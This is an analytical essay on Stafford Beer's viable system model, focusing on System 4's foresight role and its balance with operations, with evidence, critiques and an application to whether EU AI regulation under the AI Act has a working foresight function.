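# Stafford Beer's System 4 and Foresight in AI Governance

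## Beer's viable system model and what System 4 does

Stafford Beer's viable system model is a theory of what an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. It has five numbered functions, of which System 4 monitors the outside world, models the future and proposes how the organisation should adapt. Some now argue that AI regulation has no working System 4. Judging that argument depends on knowing what Beer meant by the term, because he asked for much more than a team that thinks about the future.

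Beer (1926–2002) was a British operational researcher who ran production control at a steelworks at age twenty-three and later advised companies and governments. He founded management cybernetics, which applies cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to organisations.

### Variety, Ashby's law and the five systems

In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) used "viable" in its dictionary sense, "capable of independent existence", and meant the model to apply to organisms, firms and states. Complexity threatens to overwhelm all of them. Beer measured complexity as variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take, and borrowed the term from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

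Ashby's law limits what a regulator with too little variety can do. Suppose the environment can produce 12 disturbances, the regulator has 3 possible responses, and the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so at most 3 of the 12 disturbances can end in the same outcome. At least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes therefore remain, however well the regulator chooses its responses. It would need 12 responses to hold everything to a single outcome.

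A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated world. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, argues that buffering, a spontaneous loss of variety, partly explains this. The example doesn't contradict the law's arithmetic, which assumes that different disturbances have different effects when the regulator's response stays the same. That assumption doesn't hold under buffering, so counting a regulator's responses isn't enough by itself to prove that the regulator must fail.

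Beer concluded that an outmatched regulator can reduce the variety it faces, amplify its own, or do both. He used the rule of the road as an example in *The Viable System Model: 'The Inside & Now'*, from sessions he taught to a small group at a hotel in Lampeter, Wales, in 1994. The sessions were taped and form Liverpool John Moores University's *The Falcondale Collection*. The single short instruction to keep left rules out most of what drivers might otherwise do, and so multiplies the power of the few people who police them. Beer built his whole model out of balances of this kind, which he called homeostats. A homeostat consists of two or more coupled parts that keep adjusting to each other until critical variables stay within safe limits. A factory and its market form one, as do the factory and its managers.

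The five systems are these:

- System 1 is the set of operations that do what the organisation exists to do, each with its own management.
- System 2 damps the clashes between those operations, as a timetable does in a school.
- System 3 runs present operations as a whole and allocates resources among them, even to the point of closing a profitable unit because the money would earn more elsewhere.
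- System 4 scans the environment, models the future and proposes adaptation.
- System 5 sets policy and identity, and settles what Systems 3 and 4 cannot settle between them.

The five systems are functions, not departments. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985), Beer noted that senior managers all take part in Systems 3, 4 and 5. He arrived at five by asking, each time he added a function, whether the set was sufficient for survival, and he admitted that dividing the functions differently might have given a different number. He also thought that nobody can prove a model of this sort. His confidence came from the many organisations that he and others had mapped onto it, from bakeries to national governments, though he conceded that no one had kept a systematic archive of the results. The model is therefore a widely applied diagnostic scheme, and how far it can be relied on in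 a new case depends on how well that case maps onto it.

Beer held that every viable system contains viable systems and sits inside a larger one, a property he called recursion. Each level therefore has its own System 4, which in a Lancashire weaving shed may be no more than the boss having a good idea. But the System 4s of the parts do not necessarily add up to a System 4 for the whole. Beer gave the example of an insurance group with companies in Canada, the United States, England and Hong Kong. The Canadian managers might consider opening another office in Saskatchewan, but no one at that level would consider whether the group should open in Borneo. If the group has no System 4 of its own, that possibility goes unexamined.

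An algedonic signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) is an alarm that bypasses routine reports and goes straight to the top of the system when survival may be at stake.

### "Inside and now", "outside and then"

Beer called Systems 1, 2 and 3 together "inside and now". When a student at Lampeter suggested that this left "outside and the future", Beer replied that he called it "outside and then", and that this was System 4. Liverpool John Moores University lists the two phrases as the titles of the seventh and eighth of nine sessions. The 1985 diagram uses "outside and future", which is probably clearer, since "then" in Beer's phrase means the future.

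Beer illustrated the difference with a maker of buggy whips, the long whips that drivers of small horse-drawn carts used. The man improves his machinery and his leather, cuts his costs, and cannot understand why he is losing money. He hasn't noticed that people are buying motor cars. Everything "inside and now" is in good order, and improving it further won't help him.

Beer asked the group what they would expect to find in System 4. He placed market research and research and development there, and later in the session added corporate planning, which nobody in the room had mentioned and which he said was probably the most important item. He assigned some of marketing to System 3, because selling the present product is part of running the present business. System 4 also faces a wider environment than all the markets the operating units already know. It includes things those units are too local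 to recognise and a future unknown to everyone.

### From outside information to a changed plan

Beer described the mechanism most fully in chapter 13 of *Brain of the Firm*, the 1972 book that made the model known. He was writing about companies and pictured System 4 as a "development directorate" with the right to access all information coming up from operations.

System 4 collects outside information that affects the organisation as a whole. System 3 sends up reports on operations, filtered so that routine detail doesn't overwhelm the people above, and the algedonic alarms come up alongside them. System 4 combines the outside and inside information and passes it to System 5, whose instructions travel back down by the same route. Beer called this "the biggest switch".

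This joining makes System 4 more than a news service. On Beer's account, System 5 needs two pictures, one of the outside world and one of the organisation's own attempt to match that world. Beer wrote that the organism is hallucinating if these pictures don't both agree with reality to a significant extent. A firm with excellent market intelligence and a false idea of its own factories would be hallucinating in this sense, and so would the whip maker, which had a false picture of the outside world instead.

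So System 4 must contain a model of the organisation itself. Beer thought this was true of every firm whether it knew it or not: without some such model the senior managers would have no idea what sort of firm they were running. The model might be scattered around the building in pieces, and nobody might call it a model. (Roger Conant and Ashby had published a related theorem in 1970, to the effect that the simplest of the best possible regulators must behave as an image of the system it regulates.)

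Beer started with the kind of model that advisers drew for businessmen. When a corporation sets up a subsidiary, the drawing shows capital coming in on the left of the page, from the profits of other companies in the group or from borrowing. The new firm turns it into earnings and depreciation, which together make up the cash flow. This splits into tax, dividends and money that the corporation can use again. Some of that money goes back into the subsidiary, but the drawing can't show this because the flow has already reached the right-hand edge of the page. Someone has to draw a second picture for the second period, and a third for the mature business.

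Beer corrected the linear diagram by making reinvestment a feedback loop from the output to the input, so that a single diagram serves for the firm's whole life. At the start, nothing flows round the loop and everything depends on outside capital. As earnings arrive, the loop begins to modify the input, and in a mature business it dominates. Beer drew corporate planning as a box on the loop, where it compares what is happening with what the firm intended and corrects the next round of investment.

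Planning in this sense is a continuous process rather than the writing of a document. The economy disturbs both the firm's operations and its supply of capital, so a fixed plan will miss its own targets however well it was conceived. Beer therefore said that a corporate plan "must continuously abort", meaning that revision never stops and has no natural dates, not that managers should scrap one plan after another. It saddened him that companies tied the whole process of adaptation to the annual accounts and the chairman's address.

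### Three investments and two parameters

The loop so far handles only money. Beer then expanded it using the work of his colleague R. H. Anderton, a systems engineer who had built computer versions of such models. In this version, management must keep earnings above the minimum needed for security, despite disturbances from the national economy and the money market. It must also keep its products matched to what the market wants, despite competitors and, more fundamentally, technological innovation.

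The two tasks meet in a circle. Revenue depends on how well the products, including their prices, match demand, given the economic climate and whatever other technologies could satisfy the same need. Revenue yields earnings, and earnings, with borrowing, yield investment funds. Management divides the funds three ways, and the division changes the products and the costs that will determine revenue next time round. Beer listed five control parameters in all:

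| Parameter | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| A | Investment in improving existing products |
| B | Investment in product innovation |
| C | Investment in operating efficiency |
| X | Responsiveness of the market, or its inertia |
| Y | Power to borrow money |

Management chooses A, B and C directly, while X and Y depend on other things it does. In these terms, the whip maker had put everything into A and C and nothing into B, and he could not have learned this from his figures for leather and machinery.

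The main difficulty is that the three investments pay off at different speeds, so shifting money from C to B, for example, may well make the firm look worse before it looks better. The whole system may respond slowly to a fast change, or amplify swings it should damp. Beer wanted System 4 to study these effects in the model and to monitor management's own interventions as a possible cause of the swings. Anderton went further, concluding that revenue is extremely sensitive to product match and that a largely unrecognised coupling between the money loop and the product loop destabilises both. Beer found that this helped him understand businesses he had known, but the evidence he offered was a simple theoretical model and his own recollection, so it is better to treat the conclusion as a hypothesis.

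Beer used "foresight" to mean running the model forward. The managers choose settings for the five parameters, and the model projects demand, market share or earnings over the next ten years. They then change the settings and run it again. The aim was to find out which parts of a problem are most sensitive to management's assumptions, and which policies would suffer most under a range of likely events. Beer denied that he could predict outcomes exactly. System 4 also checks the model through a second loop, in which it compares the projections with what happens, and the difference guides the next revision of the plan.

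### The control centre

System 4 is useful only if senior managers use it, so Beer gave it a room. He took the idea from the war rooms of the Second World War, where staff moved counters across relief maps as reports came in and commanders watched from a balcony. The closest example he could find in his own day was Mission Control in Houston. He banned paper from the room, which senior managers would use for formal meetings and as a club the rest of the time.

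The first wall would carry an animated diagram of the firm, with moving lines as wide as the flows they stood for, and with flashing red lights and bells for algedonic signals. On the second wall managers could call up more detail and past information. The third would show forecasts, the best that statisticians and operational researchers could produce. (Beer wanted shapes, colours and movement throughout, and hardly any digits, on the ground that people judge relative size well and handle figures badly.)

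The fourth wall was the simulator, a large diagram of the firm with a knob and an indicator for each variable. Managers would set A, B, C, X and Y by hand and watch a ten-year projection appear on a television screen. Beer thought it essential that they do this themselves and see the results at once, because sending questions to a computer department and waiting for answers would not give them a feel for how the firm behaves. He ruled out a keyboard because a senior manager "is not a typist". He estimated that the hardware would cost about £10,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of many management information schemes of the time, but this excluded the labour of making the model. Nobody had yet built such a simulator, but Beer insisted that the technology existed and that only the will of managers was missing.

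He had a chance to test that in Chile between 1971 and 1973, when Salvador Allende's government brought him in to help run its newly nationalised industries. In 1989 Beer still regarded this as the model's most significant application. The parts that dealt with the present went furthest. A telex network linked enterprises to computers in Santiago, where a program called Cyberstride searched their daily figures for early signs of change. By Beer's account, the system came to involve about 400 enterprises and some seventy per cent of the "socio-industrial economy". If a plant's managers failed to correct a problem within an agreed time, the system sent an algedonic signal to the level above. The operations room, a hexagon ten metres across, was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, although people had to work some of the screens by hand. The future-modelling part, Checo (short for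 Chilean economy), lagged well behind. Its team made tentative first runs in June 1972 and by September had an experimental model with sub-models of national income, inflation and foreign exchange. The simulations ran years ahead, but they relied on out-of-date national statistics, the team described itself as "learning the trade", and no one was anxious to rely on the results. Beer's remedy was to feed in fresh data from industry every day and rerun a ten-year simulation each time, but he never got to do it. The special simulator for the room did not materialise either, work on Checo almost stopped, and in 1973 a coup overthrew the government.

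### A System 4 in every enterprise

Although nobody had built the machine Beer described, he wrote in chapter 13 that ordinary firms always have a System 4, because he counted as System 4 whatever activities feed the highest level of decision-making. He complained that these activities are usually scattered across the organisation and that nobody acknowledges them as a single function, so System 4 is not very effective.

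In Beer's account, the head of operational research gets by through "selling" projects to whichever director will listen, while the corporate planning unit is remote from senior managers, immersed in its models and unable to influence their thinking. Beer wanted the planning function but distrusted the department, which is why he could say in passing that no such unit should exist and later praise corporate planning. Planners and operational researchers have three ways to reach senior managers. In committee, the managers treat them as an enemy who wants to interfere. Their reports go unread. Informal conversation works much better, but it exposes them to the charge of playing politics and makes success depend on personalities.

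On this definition, an organisation can have a foresight team without a working System 4, and it can perform System 4's function without such a team. Beer could therefore write in 1989 of the "effective absence" of System 4 without contradicting himself.

Beer had seen a clear case of this in Chile. The director of the national planning office, Odeplan, held ministerial status and in theory reported to the president. The office published polished work, but a member of Beer's team observed that in practice it had become an institution for preparing the national accounts and statistical reports. Beer said he knew of comparable offices in Britain, Canada, India, Italy, Denmark and Jamaica. The budget office in the Ministry of Finance controlled Chile's actual operating plan, as Beer would have expected.

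## How Systems 3 and 4 keep each other in balance

Chile had staff for both Systems 3 and 4, in its budget and planning offices, but Beer held that an organisation adapts only if the two systems keep changing each other's plans. This continuous exchange between present operations and foresight is the System 3-4 homeostat.

### How the exchange works

The exchange starts when the people doing System 4's work see a change coming and propose a response. Those in System 3 compare the proposal with the staff, money and machinery available to operations, and report how much of it they could carry out and how soon. The people in System 4 then revise the proposal, while those in System 3 revise their own plans, for example by training people so that a later version becomes feasible. This makes the exchange a homeostat rather than an approval procedure, because present operations change along with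 the proposal.

Walker (1998), in *The Viable Systems Model*, a manual for co-operatives, illustrated this with an imaginary episode at Suma, a wholefood co-operative where he had worked. A new law is about to stop shops from bagging their own goods. System 4, here one full-time planner, predicts that customers will switch from bulk goods to pre-packed ones and that Suma may need 11 more staff. System 3, a regular meeting of departmental co-ordinators, replies that Suma has plenty of machines but dangerously few people trained to run them. Because the demand is uncertain, Suma starts a training programme, recruits four people as a safety net and plans which staff could move. When the demand comes, the order pickers' productivity and accuracy fall sharply because the best pickers have gone to packing, and an algedonic signal prompts more training and transfers. When the planner next suggests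 selling fish, the co-ordinators refuse until they have enough people for packing.

The exchange turned a forecast of 11 staff into four recruits and a contingency plan, which neither side would have produced alone. Walker admitted that such a surge would have caught the real Suma by surprise. Its accountability systems worked on a three-month cycle, so a serious fall in productivity could go unnoticed for weeks or months. He added in June 1992 that Suma had recently given a co-ordinator 25 days to study the market for pre-packs, and had chosen different machinery as a result. In a small co-operative, the same people do both jobs and the exchange happens in ordinary discussion, if they set aside time to think about the future.

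### The axioms and the fourth principle

Beer stated the balance formally in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). His second axiom of management is that the variety disposed by (roughly, available to) System 3 equals the variety disposed by System 4. In practice, the people running operations must be able to deal with as many different possibilities as System 4 can put to them. His third axiom is that the variety disposed by System 5 equals the variety that Systems 3 and 4 leave unsettled.

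Beer's first three principles of organisation require that varieties match, that channels carry information faster than its senders generate it, and that nothing essential is lost when information is translated across a boundary, as when a market forecast becomes a staffing plan. The fourth adds a condition about time, that all this must go on in a continuous cycle "without hiatus or lags". In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer had already warned of trouble if an organisation's lags in carrying out changes exceed the average interval between new technological impacts. A firm that needs three years to make a change, when important new technology arrives every two, will fall further behind with each change.

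The axioms look like descriptions, because Beer wrote them as equations, but they can't be exact ones. If Systems 3 and 4 always had equal variety, the balance could never fail and System 5 would have no residue to absorb. His first principle of organisation suggests a better reading. It is that managerial, operational and environmental varieties "tend to equate", and that people should design them to do so "with minimum damage to people and to cost". So the axioms both describe and prescribe. Some sort of balance will come about whatever managers do, and Beer's advice is about reaching it cheaply and humanely. (He complained that readers had misunderstood the model as prescriptive, according to Beckford (1993), in *The Viable System Model: A More Adequate Tool for Practising Management?*, a doctoral thesis. That is hard to reconcile with his "should", unless he meant only that the model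 doesn't dictate what an organisation must decide.)

### A constructed example: 12 proposals and 4 assessments

Suppose a firm's System 4 brings 12 distinct proposals a year and its System 3 can properly assess 4. If the firm keeps the other eight waiting, the backlog grows by eight a year and reaches 24 after three years, when a new proposal would wait 24 ÷ 4 = 6 years for its turn. Few firms would put up with that, so the numbers come to match in another way. Managers drop eight proposals without looking at them, or the planners learn to bring only four, probably those least likely to annoy anyone. The varieties have equated, as one would expect from Beer's first principle, but nobody has chosen which ideas to lose.

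Counting proposals understates the gap. If the firm can accept or refuse each one independently, 12 proposals allow 2¹² = 4,096 different programmes of change, while 4 allow 2⁴ = 16.

One remedy is to group the proposals. If eight of the twelve fall into three families, and the members of each family need the same machines and skills, one assessment can cover each family. The three families and four remaining proposals then make 7 cases instead of 12. But grouping ignores differences within a family, so a good proposal may be rejected along with a poor one. Beer accepted this kind of loss in models, such as a costing that treats a plant's three shifts as identical, provided that people chose it deliberately and remembered it as a limitation.

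The firm can also increase System 3's capacity by freeing operating managers to assess proposals or giving them a simulation to test proposals in. If that raises the number of assessments from 4 to 6, one case remains for System 5, ideally one that depends on what sort of firm this is. System 5 could hardly have taken the original eight, since it would have had to assess twice as many as System 3. But it can reduce the work in advance by setting policy. A rule that the firm sells only vegetarian food eliminates the fish proposal and any others like it before anyone spends time on them.

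If the numbers are reversed, so that System 3 can assess 12 proposals but System 4 brings only 4, operating managers have spare time and little from outside to work on. They will probably refine what the firm already does. Walker's example of the result is a perfectly designed and manufactured sedan chair. Reducing System 3's capacity would make the numbers match but wouldn't help the firm, which needs System 4 to find more possibilities. Walker gave System 5 the job of dividing investment between Systems 3 and 4, according to the nature of the business and how fast its market changes. Some large co-operatives had survived without continuous planning, mostly because their markets changed slowly.

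### What happens when the exchange fails

If System 4 is missing, nobody brings System 5 questions about the future, and System 5's members are strongly drawn to operations instead. Most of them were promoted from System 3. Beer pictured them as uncomfortable "demi-gods" with no clear duties beyond being wise and pleasant. When something goes wrong in operations, they start working on the problem, which they understand very well, and never return to their own role, so System 5 collapses into System 3.

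Beer compared the result to a decerebrate cat, an animal in which an experimenter has cut the higher brain off from the rest. It stays alive on intravenous feeding and kicks when someone prods it, but it can't plan or exercise judgement. An organisation in this condition may look energetic because its leaders respond to every crisis, but they have lost any means of acting before one arrives.

Systems 3 and 4 may also both exist but have little to do with each other. Beer adopted a diagnosis of this problem from the journal *Brain and Strategy*, which in 1983 described System 3 as vulnerable to "narrow tunnel" syndrome and System 4 as exposed to "flights of imagination". Operating managers attend only to the problems in front of them. Nobody tells the planners what the firm can do, so they propose things it can't. Each side's failing gives the other a good reason not to listen, so the separation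 is likely to get worse. Beer thought this was the best argument for bringing them together in his control centre.

### The evidence

According to the catalogue of Liverpool John Moores University, Beer said at Lampeter that every major business failure he had come across was in some way deeply dependent on the failure of this homeostat. This is weak evidence because it is a consultant's recollection of firms he had examined through his own model, and "in some way" is vague. It also lacks a comparison with surviving firms. If nine in ten of those had a poor exchange between operations and foresight, finding the same in nine in ten failed firms would mean little.

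Beer had often noticed how quickly people rewrite history when an organisation dies, and he had studied such deaths only when he happened to be there. He suggested a small team of "organizational pathologists" who would rush to failing organisations, try to revive them and, if that failed, carry out a post mortem before people could change the story.

Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, tried to refute the model with a survey. They collected 349 completed questionnaires at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and used 261 of them. Most respondents were senior managers, and 181 of the 261 came from organisations with at least 50 people. Forty questions measured how well developed each of the five systems was. The System 4 questions covered, among other things, whether the firm systematically examined its external future and adapted its strategy as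 a result. Schwaninger and Scheef used organisational culture as a stand-in for viability, and respondents rated their firm on five-point scales between opposites such as open and closed, or adaptive and unadaptive.

The table gives their regression coefficients. A positive coefficient means that firms with a stronger version of that system tended to have a healthier culture, after allowing for the other systems and the firm's age and size.

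| | All 261 firms | 181 larger firms | 80 small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| System 2 | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| System 3 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| System 4 | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| System 5 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

All of these figures except −0.059, −0.003 and 0.092 are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The results therefore support Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the sample as a whole, but not System 3. In small firms, a stronger System 3 went with a worse culture. Schwaninger and Scheef suggested that central operating management now often takes team-based or virtual forms that their questions missed. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Given the System 3 result, their conclusion that they had failed to falsify a model in which all five systems are necessary seems lenient.

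They also tested whether firms with uneven scores across the five systems had worse cultures, and found no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the homeostat, because a firm that was equally bad at everything would score as balanced, and the questionnaire hardly measured the exchange between Systems 3 and 4.

The survey's design has deeper problems. The same person rated both the firm's management and its culture, and the two sets of questions overlap. A manager who has just reported that the firm adapts its strategy is likely to call the firm adaptive. Three financial indicators gave inconclusive results, and nobody followed the firms to see which survived. Schwaninger and Scheef counted 212 organisations in which no system scored above 3 out of 5, although the average firm in the survey was 53 years old. Either the questions measured the five functions poorly, or firms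 can trade for a long time without performing them well.

Two earlier doctoral theses produced broadly favourable results. Crisan Tran (2006) surveyed start-ups and found that System 4 had a significant positive influence on their viability, though her overall results were ambiguous. Frost (2005) studied communities of practice at Siemens and found a strong correlation between the model's components and the communities' long-term existence, which is closer to what Beer meant by viability than a culture score is. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) describes the model as "durable, reliable knowledge", citing case studies and a large survey. The Klagenfurt evidence supports a more modest claim, that managers who report that their firm does System 4's work also tend to report a healthy culture. It does not test whether a balance between Systems 3 and 4 helps firms survive.

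### Analogy and hindsight

Beer first derived the five systems from the human nervous system, and some critics think his model still relies on that analogy. In *Graham Berrisford on Beer and Ashby*, Berrisford (2019) argued that Beer stretched the analogy "beyond rational analysis", and that the model's successes are better explained by the experience of Beer and other consultants.

Beer denied that he was drawing an analogy between the brain and the firm. He built a rigorous model of each system and kept only the structure they shared, just as a falling apple and a weight dropped from the tower at Pisa share a law of gravitation. In *The Heart of Enterprise*, he also rebuilt the model from first principles, without relying on the brain. This is a fair answer about where the model came from, since an idea suggested by the brain can still be true of firms, but it doesn't show that the shared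 structure is what keeps firms alive. Two things can share a structure that explains little about how either works, as in Ashby's remark, which Beer repeated, that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone interested only in its extension in space and time.

It also leaves Berrisford's point about experience unanswered. Walker wrote that Beer had demonstrated efficiency gains of between 30 and 60 per cent in his consultancies, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from Beer's own involvement.

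A related worry is that the model can supply a plausible explanation for any outcome once it is known, as in Walker's account of the British inventor Clive Sinclair. Sinclair's calculators were well designed but cost too much to make, which Walker attributes to too much System 4 and too little System 3. Walker credits the success of the ZX computers to a good balance between the two, and blames the failure of the electric cars, despite their good quality and prices, on a mistake by System 4.

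Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, defended Beer on most points but conceded that it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model of a social organisation, because so many conditions attach to its survival. Beer's reply was that falsifiability is the proper test and that the model had so far survived it. But Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published report of an unsuccessful application, so the literature can't show how often the model fails. Beer also argued that an organisation's existence doesn't prove it viable, since it may soon fail. That is true of the whip makers, but it lets a defender of the model explain away any survivor that lacks a System 4. A fair test would have to rate the exchange between Systems 3 and 4 in a group of firms today, predict which will fail, and count the survivors in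 ten years.

### Power and purpose

In a 1981 critique of Beer's work in Chile, which Thomas discusses at length, Werner Ulrich distinguished intrinsic control from intrinsic motivation. Intrinsic control is a system's ability to keep itself stable without an outside controller, and intrinsic motivation is its ability to choose its own purposes and take responsibility for them. Ulrich argued that Beer's ideal of viability includes intrinsic control but leaves a system's purposes to come from outside. His point applies to the System 3-4 homeostat. System 4's proposals and System 3's tests can be in perfect balance whatever purpose they serve, and equal variety between the two systems doesn't show whether that purpose is good or who had a say in it. Ulrich wrote that the project in Chile helped workers to become better tools of production, and he called the result closer to "managerial fascism"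 than to the democratic socialism that the government intended.

Beer replied in the same journal in 1983 and discussed an exchange with Allende that he often recounted. Beer had thought of System 5 as the president, but Allende told him it was the people. In his later account of the model, Beer added that observers attribute purposes to a system, and that a health service has as many purposes as there are interests in it. He also said that the model doesn't create the problems it makes explicit. He answered critics who objected that people have free will by saying that they should by all means leave an oppressive system if they can.

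These replies don't fully meet the objection. Another president could have given a different answer from Allende's. Beer recalled that in July 1973 Allende's political opponents sent word that they would continue the project, but without the workers' participation. He found this obnoxious, but it shows that they thought the project could serve their purposes too. Leaving a country is also much harder than leaving a firm.

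Others have defended Beer on different grounds. Beckford accepted that autocrats could use the model in the short term, but argued that they would eventually fail because they must spend so much on policing people who don't share their goals. This is a hope about the long run, and an autocracy can do a great deal of harm before it fails. Thomas pointed to the conditions that Allende's coalition had set out to change. The coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Raising production could give such people more freedom in practice, whatever its effect on democracy at work. Thomas also held that the model is value-free and not to blame for how people use it. That defence concedes much of Ulrich's point, because anyone who applies a value-free model must decide separately whose survival is at stake and who speaks for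 System 5.

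## The argument that AI regulation lacks a working System 4

Anyone who uses Beer's model to argue that AI regulation lacks a working System 4 must first decide where the regulatory system begins and ends, which is difficult. In the Lampeter sessions, transcribed in *Stafford Beer On Managerial Cybernetics*, students tried to model a Welsh parliament and had trouble finding its System 1. They suggested constituencies, and the conversation soon moved on to ministers and political parties.

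### Where to draw the boundary

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a good test case because few AI laws are as detailed. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in fields such as education and employment, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

Suppose the viable system is the regime that applies this law. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office do the daily supervising, so they are System 1, and the companies they supervise belong to the environment. The Commission also runs much of the regime as a whole, which is System 3's work. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, decide what the law is for and so act as System 5. The Commission does most of System 4's work too, watching the technology and proposing changes to the rules. Beer's model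 allows one body to fill both roles, but officials who do both jobs may well neglect System 4's work whenever enforcement gets busy.

Other people perform the functions if the boundary moves. The assignments in this table are an interpretation, since Beer never discussed AI regulators.

| Boundary | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's regime | National authorities, AI Office supervisors | The Commission | Mostly the Commission | Parliament and Council |
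| A state | Ministries and agencies, including AI regulators | The finance ministry and other central managers | Planning and foresight units | The government or, as Allende said, the people |
| The whole AI sector | Developers and firms that use AI | Nobody clearly | Developers' research and strategy teams | Nobody clearly |

States appear to have at least some form of System 4. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identified eight foresight methods in national AI strategies, though governments differed greatly in how they built these methods into their decisions. A more likely problem at the national level is that a planning unit's work never reaches the AI regulator.

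The AI sector as a whole lacks a System 5 more than a System 4. Developers study where the technology is going because their businesses depend on it, but nobody can turn what they learn into policy for the whole sector. In *FIELD STATION as a viable system*, Belshaw reaches a similar view of the field his own business works in, finding "some System 4" but "nothing you could honestly call a System 5". It is also doubtful whether a collection of competing firms is a viable system in Beer's sense. The claim that System 4 is missing is therefore most plausible for the regulatory regime itself.

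### Pérez Ríos's headless chicken

*The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* (Pérez Ríos, 2025) is the most developed application of Beer's model to the effects of AI on society. Pérez Ríos begins every diagnosis with the system's identity, purpose and boundary. He then divides its environment into levels, checks each level for Beer's five systems and the channels between them, and checks that the levels fit together. For AI he uses seven levels: the individual, local communities, regions, countries, Europe, the world and the planet.

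His taxonomy lists 26 common faults, or pathologies. Four concern the division into levels, 17 concern the five systems, and five concern the flow of information. He compares them to the names of diseases, which let doctors quickly tell each other what is wrong with a patient.

An organisation is a "headless chicken" if its System 4 is missing or doesn't work properly. Pérez Ríos's example is a country that is slow to adopt AI literacy programmes or to anticipate emerging risks, and so fails to adapt as AI changes social life and public debate. In "dissociation of System 4 and System 3", both systems do their own work but don't interact as they should. His example is a democratic nation that draws up strategic plans for AI but fails to carry them out. The planning and operating bodies may have misunderstood each other, or the planners may have ignored what the operating bodies needed and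 could manage.

Other entries in the taxonomy can produce the same symptoms. A government may have bodies for AI ethics and AI policy but nobody who oversees AI as a whole, so it will miss broader trends. It may also lack algedonic channels, so that nobody who could act learns of unexpected harms, such as discriminatory decisions.

Pérez Ríos's examples are only illustrations, because he names no regulator that he has examined and found to be a headless chicken, and he gives no test for telling one pathology from another in practice. This matters for his literacy example. When the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, they weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy instead. According to the law's preamble, experience showed that the strict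 duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. The change was therefore a response to information from operations. Although its outcome looks like a case of the headless chicken pathology, it tells us little about whether anyone was looking ahead.

Few others have made the argument in Beer's terms. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) applies his model to AI itself and suggests that general intelligence may come from viable systems nested inside one another rather than from a single AI model. Systems Thinking Alliance's *Dialogue Beer Ackoff Checkland on AI* (2026) is an imagined conversation that lists an earlier book by Pérez Ríos among its sources.

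Similar complaints are common in work that doesn't use Beer's terms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) criticises regulation that responds only once a technology is economically embedded or politically hard to reverse. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulators should act as stewards of evolving systems, but supports this with an invented scenario rather than a real case. Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, is closer to Beer in defining regulation as the process through which a system adapts to disturbances. He scored the Act against 16 criteria and judged it seriously inadequate, though he acknowledges that the scores are subjective.

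### A draft overtaken by ChatGPT

The drafting of the AI Act offers firmer evidence. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so that a system for medical diagnosis would face strict duties and one for writing stories would not. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made it obvious that one model could do both. Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that even the most flexible reading of the draft could not have fitted such a model into a classification by purpose. Lawmakers had to add a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, with the amount of computation used in training as one threshold. Schrepel thinks they could do this only because the Act was still a draft.

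This looks like a failure of System 4. In 2020, the year before the Commission's draft, OpenAI had already published GPT-3, a single model that could translate, answer questions and write stories. But lawmakers hadn't completely missed the problem, since the Council's negotiators were already working on provisions for general-purpose AI in late 2021. ChatGPT made the matter urgent, acting more like an algedonic signal than a forecast. The speed of the response also had a drawback. Clarke complains that the resulting definition of a general-purpose model is so vague that it invites an enormous range of interpretations.

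### Sensors without reflexes

Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, has also studied how well EU laws can change after adoption. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he assesses eight digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria, such as whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects and who can start a revision. He concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". He finds that about three-quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision.

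Schrepel draws on complexity science, not Beer, so mapping his findings onto System 4 is an interpretation. Read that way, they fit dissociation better than the headless chicken, because information comes in but doesn't reliably change the rules. His 14 criteria also leave out much of what Beer wanted, since a regulator could meet them all by measuring the effects of its existing rules, without modelling what AI might do in five years.

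The AI Act's review clause, *Article 112*, has a similar bias. The European Commission must assess every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. Broader reports are due in August 2028, 2029 and 2031. The Commission must pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, the state of technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, nearly all of which are "inside and now" concerns.

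Paragraph 10 is more outward-looking, as it concerns revisions in response to new technology. Schrepel wrote that the Commission "may" propose these, and he called the difference between "may" and "shall" decisive. But the official text has "shall, if necessary", so the Commission has a duty to propose revisions, although it decides when they are necessary. Schrepel's complaint about discretion therefore still applies, but less strongly.

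### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has revised its own regime through the Digital Omnibus, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. Most duties for high-risk AI were to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

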